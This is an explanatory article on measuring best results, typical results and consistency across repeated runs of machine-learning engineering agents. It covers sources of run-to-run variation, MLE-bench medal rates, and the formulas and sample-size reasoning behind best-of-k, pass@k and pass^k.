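# Best results and consistency in repeated runs of machine-learning engineering agents

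## Machine-learning engineering agents and repeated runs

Machine-learning engineering is the work of turning a data set into a model that predicts well. It involves cleaning the data, choosing a type of model, training it, measuring its errors and trying again. Language models now do much of this work on their own, for hours at a time, as agents. An *agent* here means a language model together with its *harness*, the program that runs the commands the model writes, controls how much of the earlier work the model sees at each step, and ends the session.

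A machine-learning engineering agent seldom does the same thing twice when given the same task. One attempt may produce an excellent model, another a mediocre one, and another a file that the grading program cannot read. Evaluating an agent therefore requires separate measures of its best result, its typical result, and how often it fails. Someone who can run ten attempts and tell a good result from a bad one cares mostly about the best result, while someone who runs one attempt overnight and will use whatever it produces cares about the typical result and the failure rate.

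### One run from start to finish

A *run* is one complete, independent attempt at a task, from the starting files to the final submission. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) made 584 runs of one small task. The agent must predict whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight facts such as the carrier, route and departure time. It starts with written rules, data on 100,000 flights from 2005, and a working training script that uses XGBoost, a common method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Success is measured by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The starting script scores 0.7148.

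The agent then works in a loop. It edits the training script, perhaps to add a variable or change the size of the trees, and calls a second script that trains the model and scores it on another 100,000 flights, from 2006. The agent uses this *validation score* to decide whether to keep the edit, then tries something else. Each run allows 40 such experiments of at most two minutes each. The agent's submission is the version of the training script it leaves at the end. The researchers re-run that version, out of the agent's reach, on a million further flights from 2006, and only the resulting *held-out score* counts for the final judgement. The researchers keep the two scores separate because an agent that tries 40 variants and keeps the one with the highest validation score has partly fitted its choice to the quirks of the validation data.

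Runs on larger tasks follow the same pattern but with more detours. *ScienceFlow* (Huawei's ScienceFlow Team, 2026) traces a 24-hour run in which an agent built models to tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. The agent started with neural networks and got stuck. It went back to an earlier saved state and trained tree models on features the networks had extracted from the images, then tried another approach that didn't help and went back again. Over the day, its validation error fell from 0.1100 to 0.0597. The team plotted the held-out scores after the run, and the agent never saw them.

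Researchers compare runs of the same *configuration*, meaning the same model, harness, prompt, tools, and budget of time and computing power. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six configurations of the flight task 52 times each. Two runs of the same configuration differed by 0.0147 AUC on average, which is more than half the agents' average improvement of about 0.027 over the starting script.

### Where the randomness comes in

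The most obvious source of variation between runs is the text the model generates. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so in theory two runs should match word for word.

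Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the commercial services most people use to run language models give varying answers even at temperature 0. In the passage quoted by Willison (2025), the main cause is the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes from moment to moment. Batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can change the last digit of the sum. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one is chosen.

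People who run their own servers can stop batching from changing a model's output by using arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on the batch. Customers who use someone else's server cannot make that change. The routines also slow inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version.

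Agents' results still vary substantially between runs at temperature 0. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs at that setting. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. At temperature 0, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run, and temperature 0 did not make results steadier than the usual setting in any of their configurations. Both studies concern general programming rather than machine learning, but the agents are of the same kind, and there is no obvious reason for the underlying arithmetic to be more consistent on machine-learning tasks.

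A hosted model can also change between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every harness and the name of every model, but they could not control the provider's software build or request routing, which may change at any time. They count any such changes as part of the variation they measured, which is reasonable because a paying user would encounter them too.

Machine learning itself also adds randomness. Many training methods start from random numbers or shuffle the data, and a *seed* is the number that fixes those random choices. In the flight task, retraining a finished script from scratch changed its AUC by only about 0.0002, but neural networks can be much more sensitive to the seed.

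Hardware affects results because runs have deadlines, and a training job that runs slowly on a busy machine leaves time for fewer experiments. When a benchmark measures speed, timing noise also affects the scores. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, had agents make scientific programs run faster, and found that timing the same finished programs again changed an agent's score by about 1.5 points out of 100. Scores from fresh runs of two of the agents varied more, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points, so timing noise does not account for most of the spread.

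These differences can grow, because each step of a run feeds the next. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs at temperature 0 tried to fix a fault in Django, a toolkit for building websites, and produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file while the other searched a whole directory, and only the second fixed the fault. In a machine-learning task, an agent that settles on neural networks in its first hour may spend the rest of the day refining them, whether or not they were the right choice.

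Reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, has had the same problem. Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that random variation between training runs made reported improvements hard to interpret, and Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparisons based on a few runs per task were unreliable. Agents add another source of variation to the differences between random seeds, because the language model can make different choices in each run.

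### MLE-bench and its medals

The best-known set of tasks for these agents is MLE-bench, which Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built at OpenAI from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best predictive model for a given data set. The competitions cover images, text, sound and tables, and the researchers rated 22 as low complexity, 38 as medium and 15 as high. An agent gets the competition's description and data, and in the standard set-up has 24 hours and one graphics processor. A tool checks whether the agent's submission has a valid format but gives no score, so the agent can get a validation score only by setting aside some of the training data.

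The grading program then places the submission on the leaderboard of the original human contest and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal by Kaggle's rules. Bronze requires finishing in the top 10% of a contest with a thousand teams or more, but only in the top 40% of one with fewer than a hundred. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

In 2024 the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview model in AIDE, a harness designed for Kaggle competitions. With one attempt per competition, it won medals in 16.9% of them. With eight attempts, it won at least one medal in 34.1%. An older model, GPT-4o, went from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six, about the same as o1-preview with one.

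Only 82.8% of o1-preview's runs, and 54.9% of GPT-4o's in the same harness, produced a submission that the program could grade. Some agents never used the format checker, although their instructions encouraged it. Others ended their runs early by issuing commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk. Longer runs did not guarantee better results. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours, its medal count sometimes fell from one hour to the next because AIDE did not always pick the best of its own solutions.

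The harness also made a large difference. GPT-4o's score fell from 8.7% in AIDE to 4.4% in OpenHands and 0.8% in MLAB, both general-purpose harnesses. Each score therefore applies to a specific configuration rather than to the model in general.

Newer systems have surpassed those figures. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in 78.2% of the 75 competitions, averaged over three six-hour runs, for a system in which Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol take turns working on the same files. Claude Opus 5 alone reached 72.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol alone reached 68.0%, each in its maker's harness. In November, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48. It called the 76.0% the highest result yet on the full set, although *Humanize MLE Agents* had reported 78.2% a month earlier.

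| System | Medal rate, all 75 competitions | Time limit | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview in AIDE (2024) | 16.9% | 24 hours | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 68.0% | 6 hours | 3 |
| ScienceFlow | 70.2% | 24 hours | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 72.4% | 6 hours | 3 |
| Pro² Agent | 76.0% | 48 hours | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in turns | 78.2% | 6 hours | 3 |

The rows differ in both hardware and time, so small gaps between them mean little. The leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* code repository lists a system from February 2026 at 77.8%, but marks that score as using leaked test answers. In a few of the competitions, files the agent can read contain the answers.

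Agents now rarely fail outright on these tasks. Pro² Agent produced a valid submission for every competition. The remaining gap is mostly between decent models and medal-winning ones, and it is widest on the 15 hardest competitions, where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each working alone, won medals in 46.7% of them.

OpenAI recommends running each competition at least three times because, although the grading is deterministic, agents "can be quite high-variance". The usual obstacle is computing time. Running all 75 competitions once, at 24 hours each, takes 1,800 GPU-hours, which may be why the Pro² figures each come from a single run.

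### What one medal rate leaves out

Two agents can have the same success rate on a single attempt, which researchers write as pass@1, but differ in consistency. Either pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed, can distinguish them. For example, if one agent wins medals in the same half of competitions every time and another has an even chance in every competition, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts at each competition, the first agent wins at least one medal in half of the competitions, while the second does so in 99.6%. The first wins a medal on all eight attempts in half of the competitions, and the second in 0.4%.

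Real agents fall somewhere between the two, and the 2024 figures for o1-preview show roughly where. If o1-preview had had the same 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight attempts would have earned at least one medal in about 77% of them. The actual figure was 34.1%, so it had little or no chance in most competitions. The two percentages also imply that, in competitions where it won any medal, about four of the eight attempts earned one on average.

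Averages have since become much steadier from run to run. ScienceFlow won 54, 53 and 51 medals in its three passes through the 75 competitions. These totals do not show whether the medals came from the same competitions each time. In *ReFold* (2026), a study of how agents manage long histories of their own work, one configuration ran twice on the same 50 programming tasks and solved 37, then 39. Although the total changed by only two, eight tasks had different outcomes, with three solved only in the first run and five only in the second.

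## Measuring the best result, the typical result and consistency

When an agent's score varies from run to run, any single number leaves out most of the distribution of scores. The mean and median describe a typical run. Best-of-k and pass@k describe the best of several runs, while pass^k and the low percentiles describe how dependable the agent is. Researchers can estimate all of these from one set of repeated runs, and agents often rank differently depending on the measure.

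### A constructed example

The scores in this example are made up. Two agents each make ten runs of one task, which a grading program scores from 0 to 1, higher being better. Sorted from lowest to highest, the scores are:

- Steady agent: 0.62, 0.64, 0.65, 0.65, 0.66, 0.66, 0.67, 0.68, 0.68, 0.69
- Erratic agent: 0, 0, 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95

The erratic agent's three zeros are runs that left no file the grading program could read.

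| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.375 |
| 10th percentile | 0.62 | 0 |
| Completion rate | 100% | 70% |
| Run-to-run standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Expected worst of 3 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Expected best of 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Expected best of 3 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Expected best of 5 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The median is the middle score, which with ten runs is halfway between the fifth and sixth scores. The 10th percentile is the score that a tenth of the runs fall at or below. With ten runs, that is the lowest score, so one unlucky run can change it a lot. The completion rate is the share of runs that produce something the program can score, however low the score is.

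The erratic agent's mean depends on how one counts its failures. Leaving out the three unreadable files would raise it from 0.39 to 0.56. Counting them as zero is reasonable on this task but not on some others. In the flight-delay task, even guessing earns more than zero, and a user whose agent failed would still have the starting script. On tasks that measure error, zero would be a perfect score. The median avoids most of this problem because it stays the same whatever score the failures get, as long as fewer than half the runs fail and the failures rank below every completed run.

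### The expected best of several runs

The ten runs already on record can be used to estimate the score someone would get by making three runs and keeping the best. They contain 120 different groups of three, and the estimate is the average of the best score in each group.

Nobody has to list the groups. The erratic agent's top score, 0.95, is the best in every group that includes it. There are 36 such groups, because there are 36 ways to pick its two companions from the other nine runs. The next score, 0.85, is the best in the 28 groups that draw both companions from the eight runs below it. The counts continue downwards through 21, 15, 10, 6 and 3 to 1, for the group made of the three lowest scores. Weighting each score by its count gives the expected best of three:

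(36 × 0.95 + 28 × 0.85 + 21 × 0.70 + 15 × 0.55 + 10 × 0.45 + 6 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.10 + 1 × 0) / 120 = 0.73

The same calculation gives 0.68 for the steady agent, so the erratic agent is ahead even though its mean is 0.27 lower. The erratic agent takes the lead only at the third run; with two runs, the steady agent is still ahead by 0.67 to 0.61.

For the general formula, write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, and r(1) to r(n) for the scores of n runs sorted from lowest to highest. Then:

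expected best-of-k = the sum, for i from k to n, of r(i) × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training models, gives the formula in this form. Sorting the scores in the opposite order gives the expected worst of k runs. The best-of-k calculation assumes that someone picks the run with the best held-out score. This is called oracle selection, and a real user can't do it.

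Any variation between runs makes the expected best higher than the mean. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of a public ranking of language models, includes a short proof. If a single run has probability F of scoring at or below some value, the best of N independent runs scores that low only if all N do. The probability of that is F to the power N, which is smaller than F unless F is 0 or 1, so the best of several runs tends to be higher. With two runs, the expected best exceeds the mean by half the average gap between them. In the flight-delay experiment that gap was 0.0147 AUC, so keeping the better of two runs would add about 0.007, roughly a quarter of the 0.027 that agents gained on average over the starting script.

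For larger k, the expected best score can be approximated by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). It is then the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation that depends on k: about 0.85 for three runs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Liu and colleagues' two speed-up agents had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. Reporting the best of five runs would add about 3 points to the first agent's average and 5 to the second's, so the agents would appear about two points apart even if their averages were equal.

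The approximation works well for the steady agent, giving 0.68 with three runs. For the erratic agent it gives 0.70, compared with 0.73 from the count over groups, because scores that cluster at zero do not follow a bell curve. With twenty runs the multiplier is 1.87, and the approximation puts the erratic agent's expected best at 1.07, above the maximum possible score of 1.

An alternative to the group-counting formula is to draw scores *with replacement*, so that the same run can appear in a group more than once. Researchers who tune a model's settings also try many versions and keep the best, and they first estimated the expected best this way. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased formula, meaning one that is right on average. For the erratic agent's best of three, drawing with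 replacement gives 0.69 instead of 0.73.

A formula that is right on average can still be less accurate in a single use than a biased one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, simulated thousands of sets of 30 scores. Of the three formulas they tried, the unbiased one gave the most scattered estimates, and the one based on drawing with replacement came closest to the truth overall. They then took two real text classifiers, each trained with 100 different settings, and used only 15 to 30 of the results for each. The unbiased formula led to the wrong choice of classifier more often than the biased ones did. In that test k equaled the number of results, n, so the unbiased estimate was just the highest score observed. When k is well below n, the choice of formula matters less, and the unbiased formula has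 the advantage that labs with different numbers of runs can compare their figures.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Many tasks are judged as pass or fail, such as whether a program passes its tests or an MLE-bench submission wins a medal. If c of a task's n runs succeed, both measures can again be calculated by counting groups of runs.

A group of k runs contains no success if all of its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. Every other group has at least one success, so:

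pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

A group consists entirely of successes if all of its members come from the c successes, so:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

When there are fewer than k runs to choose from, the count is zero. The formula for pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which dealt with short programs. One success among many attempts is enough there because anyone can check the programs by running tests. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for work where each customer gets one conversation and every conversation has to go well.

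If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, pass@k is the expected best score in k runs and pass^k is the expected worst. At k = 1, both equal c/n, the plain success rate. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

With a pass mark of 0.6, the erratic agent passes 3 of its 10 runs. Its pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 0.71, and its pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.008. The steady agent passes every time and scores 1 on both measures.

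Putting the observed success rate straight into the probability formula, instead of counting, gives biased estimates of both measures. For the erratic agent, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66 for pass@3 and 0.3³ = 0.027 for pass^3. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that the shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. It overestimates pass^k, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The shortcut amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so it can count the same successful run three times, which is no evidence that three new runs would all succeed.

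Some researchers also report consistency as a ratio. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1. A ratio of 1 means that the agent either always or never succeeds at each task. Because the ratio separates consistency from average success, an agent that solves the same 5% of tasks every time also scores 1. The average should therefore be reported with the ratio.

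### What an average over tasks can hide

For a benchmark with many tasks, one has to compute pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average the results, because applying the formula to the average success rate gives a different answer. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so its pass@1 is 35%. Averaging over tasks gives a pass^2 of 19% and a pass@2 of 51%, whereas applying the formulas to the 35% average gives 12% and 58%.

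The two imaginary medal winners from the previous section both have a pass@1 of 50%. The one that always wins in the same half of the tasks has a pass@8 and a pass^8 of 50%, while the one with an even chance on every task has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%. These are the extremes for that average, and every other mixture of tasks gives values between them. It is therefore almost impossible to judge consistency from an average success rate without the results for each task.

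When k equals the number of runs, n, the two measures show what share of the tasks the agent solved every time, sometimes or never. Pass@n is the share it solved at least once and pass^n is the share it solved every time, so the difference between them is the share it solved only sometimes. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent ten times on tasks in ordinary desktop software. Its pass@10 was about 78% and its pass^10 about 36%, so it solved about 42% of the tasks only sometimes and about 22% never.

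### Thinkingbox-Bench, where the ranking changes

The clearest evidence that the choice of measure changes the ranking comes from office work, where runs take little compute. By contrast, 20 passes through MLE-bench in its standard set-up would take 36,000 GPU-hours for each configuration. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 models that were each run 20 times on 507 office tasks, or 10,140 runs per model.

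The tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench take place in five invented businesses, including a shop, a hotel chain and a car insurer. In each run, the agent talks with a customer or employee played by another language model. It has to look up records, follow the company's written policy and make the right changes in the database, such as refunding one item of an order. A program then compares the database with the state it should be in. The run fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra, and in 30 of the tasks the agent's final message must also meet a condition.

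| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 rank fifth and sixth of the 18 on pass@1, with almost equal scores. Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, while GPT-6 Astra ranks eleventh. On pass^20, GPT-6 Astra ranks second with 46.89%, just behind Claude Opus 5 with 47.53%, and Kimi-K3 scores only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 leads on both pass@1 and pass^20 but ranks ninth on pass@20. Kimi-K3 would suit someone who can make many attempts and recognise a correct one. For a job that runs once and unchecked, GPT-6 Astra would do about as well as Kimi-K3 on average, and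 its more consistent results would let the user find out in advance which tasks not to give it.

Li and colleagues calculated the published pass^20 figures with the shortcut formula, which makes models look more consistent than they were. They chose it because the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with even one failure in 20 runs, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. Kimi-K3's published pass^20 is 17.6%, but it passed all 20 runs on only 68 tasks, or 13.4%. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, did so on 70 tasks, yet its published figure is lower, at 15.53%. The 47.53% for Claude Opus 5, however, matches 241 out of 507 tasks, so it seems to be a plain count. The top two places are the same under either method.

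The experiment also shows that completion rate can be a poor measure of success. Of nearly 80,000 failed runs by 12 of the models, 85% ended cleanly, with a final message that marked the job as done. The equivalent in machine-learning engineering is a valid submission with a poor score.

These gaps could be larger or smaller in machine-learning engineering, because runs of office tasks are much shorter and part of their variation comes from the simulated customer, whose wording changes each time. But the arithmetic that lets two models with equal averages differ so much in consistency applies to any set of tasks.

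Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals in a smaller study, *Claw-Eval*, which ran 14 models three times each on 199 office and consulting tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass@3 at 82.9%, but Sonnet scored 67.8% on pass^3 and Gemini 57.8%.

Ye and colleagues also deliberately gave each of the agents' tool calls up to a 60% chance of an error or a delay. Pass@3 barely changed, while pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points. Reporting only pass@3 would have missed nearly all of the effect. Coping with faulty tools is one of several parts of reliability that repeated runs under fixed conditions do not measure.

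### How the estimates can mislead

Estimates of pass^k become very noisy when k is close to the number of runs. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 out of 10 runs. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which they interpret as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. But if an agent succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

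There is no slip in the arithmetic. The formula is right on average, but a single set of ten runs can give a wildly different figure. For an agent whose true success rate is 80%, the possibilities are:

| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

The estimates average 16.8%, which is the true value, but more than 60% of them are 2.2% or less. The standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is 30 percentage points. The shortcut formula happens to give 16.8% for 8 successes, but its average over many sets of ten runs is 28.7%, which is much too high.

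The real results in *AgentWorld* are just as unstable. One customer-service agent checked whether a purchase qualified for a refund, with several types of simulated customer and 16 runs for each type. Depending on the customer type, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs, a success rate of 0.88 or 0.94. The corresponding pass^8 was 0.23 or 0.50, so one additional success more than doubled it. A pass^3 from the same runs would be far steadier. Reporting a smaller k takes no extra computing, while making more runs does, and how many are worth making depends on the intended comparison.

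Milletarì and Kundu give exact formulas for the standard errors of both measures, but the formulas need the true success rate. Substituting the observed rate gives a standard error of zero when an agent has succeeded in all of its runs or in none. For a perfect record, that zero is misleading because, as the table shows, an agent that fails one time in five still has about a one-in-nine chance of succeeding in all of ten runs.

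When scores are continuous, evaluators must also choose a pass mark. In the constructed example, the steady agent's pass^3 is 1 at a mark of 0.60, 0.47 at 0.65 and 0.03 at 0.67. At 0.70 the steady agent never passes, so its pass@3 is zero. The erratic agent has no scores between 0.55 and 0.70, so its pass@3 stays at 0.71 and its pass^3 at 0.008 for all of these marks. Raising the mark from 0.60 to 0.70 therefore changes which agent has the higher pass@3.

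Real results can be less sensitive to the choice of pass mark, particularly when they combine many tasks. Ye and colleagues count a run as a pass if it scores above 0.75 out of 1, and they repeated their pass^3 ranking with marks from 0.70 to 0.80. The rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. In MLE-bench the mark is the bronze-medal line, which represents a different level of quality in each competition. An agent that finishes just below that line in every run has a medal rate of zero, so readers have to look at its scores to see that it came close each time.

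Pass@k can show that the present model is able to produce a solution. Milletarì and Kundu point out that it neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after more training, because training changes the model and pass@k describes repeated runs of the model as it is. People sometimes treat it as a forecast anyway, reasoning that training can turn occasional successes into regular ones.

Their own example fits the idea of occasional successes becoming regular ones. They compared Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox-Bench before and after reinforcement learning on other tasks of the same type. Pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, although the success rate fell on 126 tasks while rising on 291. The estimates of pass^k also rose, but pass@k showed no statistically significant change at k = 5 or k = 20. The training seems mostly to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve. This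 is a result from one model trained in one way, so it doesn't establish a usual pattern.

All of these measures also carry uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and more runs cannot remove it. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of an average success rate into two parts. With M tasks and n runs of each:

variance = (variance of the true success rates between tasks) / M + (average of p × (1 − p) over the tasks) / (n × M)

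where p is a task's true success rate. Only the second part shrinks as n grows. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48% and its standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would give 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

The larger figure is the right one for claims about tasks of this kind in general. If a claim covers only these 20 tasks, the between-task part does not apply, and more runs can make the estimate as precise as the budget allows.

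## Deciding how many runs to make and which ones to count

Before they see any scores, researchers have to state the question, fix the configuration, choose the number of runs and write down which failures will count. After the runs, they compute an interval around the result, treating all runs of one task as a group. The order matters because the number of runs depends on the question, and because someone who decides which failures to excuse after seeing the scores knows which agent each choice favours.

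### The question and the configuration

In the flight-delay task, agents using one of the models improved on the starting script by 2.7 times the run-to-run standard deviation, a gain large enough to see in a few runs. The agents differed from one another by much less, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling two of them apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. They advise planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision. A team that would switch agents only for a gain of 0.02 AUC does not need to make enough runs to detect a gain of 0.004.

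What to repeat also depends on the question. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that improve an agent over many rounds by rewriting its prompt, notes or harness. A finished prompt's score varies between tests, and each new run of the method produces a different prompt, so testing one prompt many times can't show how good the next one will be. Similarly, retraining an agent's submitted model with ten seeds doesn't show what the agent would submit in another run. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu and colleagues roughly estimate that variation from re-scoring finished programs accounted for only about a third of the variance between GPT-6 Astra's full runs.

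Keeping the configuration fixed means recording every part of it, including software versions and hardware, and changing nothing between runs. Lowering the temperature is a poor way to get steadier scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour. In software-repair experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, temperature 0 did not make scores steadier. One model, DeepSWE-Preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature but only 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same harness.

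### A test of 432 configurations

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an agent's score depends on its configuration and how much on chance. Agents were given four scientific tasks, each with a published specialist model that the agent had to find and write code to run. The tasks were to estimate the redshift of 20 galaxies from images, answer 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy, identify which of 613 DNA sequences switch genes on, and predict how 300 RNA molecules fold. On the multiple-choice questions, the specialist model was worse than the agent's own language model, so relying on it could lower the agent's score.

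The researchers varied five parts of the configuration and tried every combination, for 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. Each configuration ran five times on each task, for 2,160 runs per task and 8,640 across all tasks. Extra grids with other models and with a scoring tool brought the total to 18,240. Each run was limited to 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and the language-model use for the main grid would have cost only about $2,000 at list prices.

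In the main grid, 80.7% of runs submitted an answer before time ran out. In 42% of the configurations, some of the five runs finished and others didn't. That share ranged from 18% on the astronomy questions to 72% on RNA folding, and it was 14% and 8% on two medical tasks that the researchers added with a smaller grid. The risk of relying on a single run therefore depends heavily on the task.

On the three tasks where the specialist beat the language model alone, Wiedmann and colleagues scored each run by the share of the gap between them that the agent closed. They counted a run as a genuine attempt if it beat a trivial answer by a set margin. Among genuine attempts, configuration explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and the other 53.9% was variation between repeated runs of the same configuration. Across all completed runs, configuration explained 39.4%. They report both figures because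 selecting runs by their results can bias the estimate.

| Part of the configuration | Levels | Effect, in run-to-run standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the task | 4, from none to a full recipe | 1.45 to 1.93 |
| Size of the language model | 3 | 0.17 to 1.25 |
| Whether the agent writes out and keeps its reasoning | 3 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Time limit | 3 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Instructions to check its own work | 4 | 0.08 to 0.13 |

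The effect is the difference in average score between the best and worst levels, and the ranges cover the three tasks. Information had the largest effect on all three. Every completed run on the redshift task matched the specialist's score when the agent had the full recipe. About nine in ten completed runs with no information did not count as genuine attempts.

Asking agents to check their work made almost no difference. About three quarters of the runs checked only the format of their answer, and the share that compared it with reference data rose from 19% with no instruction to 22% with the strongest one. A tool that scored the current answer on request changed this behaviour much more, and raised the share of the gap closed from 0.82 to 0.92 for one model and from 0.87 to 0.89 for another. The tool used the correct answers, which real users don't have, so scoring against a validation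 set would probably help less.

The ranking of the five parts doesn't hold for every model. For Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more than information did on all three tasks. The ranking may also differ in runs that last a day.

### The number of runs for a comparison

Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs per configuration. Their 46.1% is also the *reliability* of a single run: the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between configurations. Averaging several runs raises it:

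reliability of an average of n runs = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one run. With r = 0.46, five runs give 2.3 / 2.84, or about 0.81, just above the 0.8 that researchers commonly accept. The number of runs needed to reach 0.8 was between 4 and 8 on each of the three tasks. On the astronomy questions it was 54, because nearly every run used the same weak specialist and the configurations hardly differed.

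Comparing two particular agents calls for a different calculation. If each agent makes n runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of sd × √(2/n), where sd is the run-to-run standard deviation. A test at the usual 5% level declares a difference when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% *power*), the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × sd²/gap², which rounds to:

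runs of each agent = 16 × sd² / gap²

| True gap between the agents | Calculation | Runs of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 standard deviations | 16 / 3.24 | 5 |
| 1 standard deviation | 16 / 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 16 / 0.25 | 64 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when the number is small, because it treats the standard deviation as known. If the evaluator has to estimate it from the same runs, five runs of each agent give about a 70% chance of detecting a gap of 1.8 standard deviations, and six are needed for 80%. Comparing one agent with a fixed score, such as that of a starting script, takes half as many runs because only the agent's score varies.

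Estimating an agent's success rate on a single pass-or-fail task takes many runs. The standard deviation of one result is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the success rate, which is close to 0.5 for middling rates. Distinguishing an agent that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 50% takes about 92 runs of each.

### Why the advice ranges from five runs to dozens

The advice varies because the gaps between configurations vary. The 432 configurations ranged from agents with no information to agents with a complete recipe, so many of the gaps were large. But if the configurations' true scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 46.1% figure implies that two picked at random differ by about one standard deviation on average. Only about one pair in six would differ by more than 1.8 standard deviations. Five runs are therefore enough to rank a varied set of configurations fairly well, but not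 to determine which configuration is better in most pairs.

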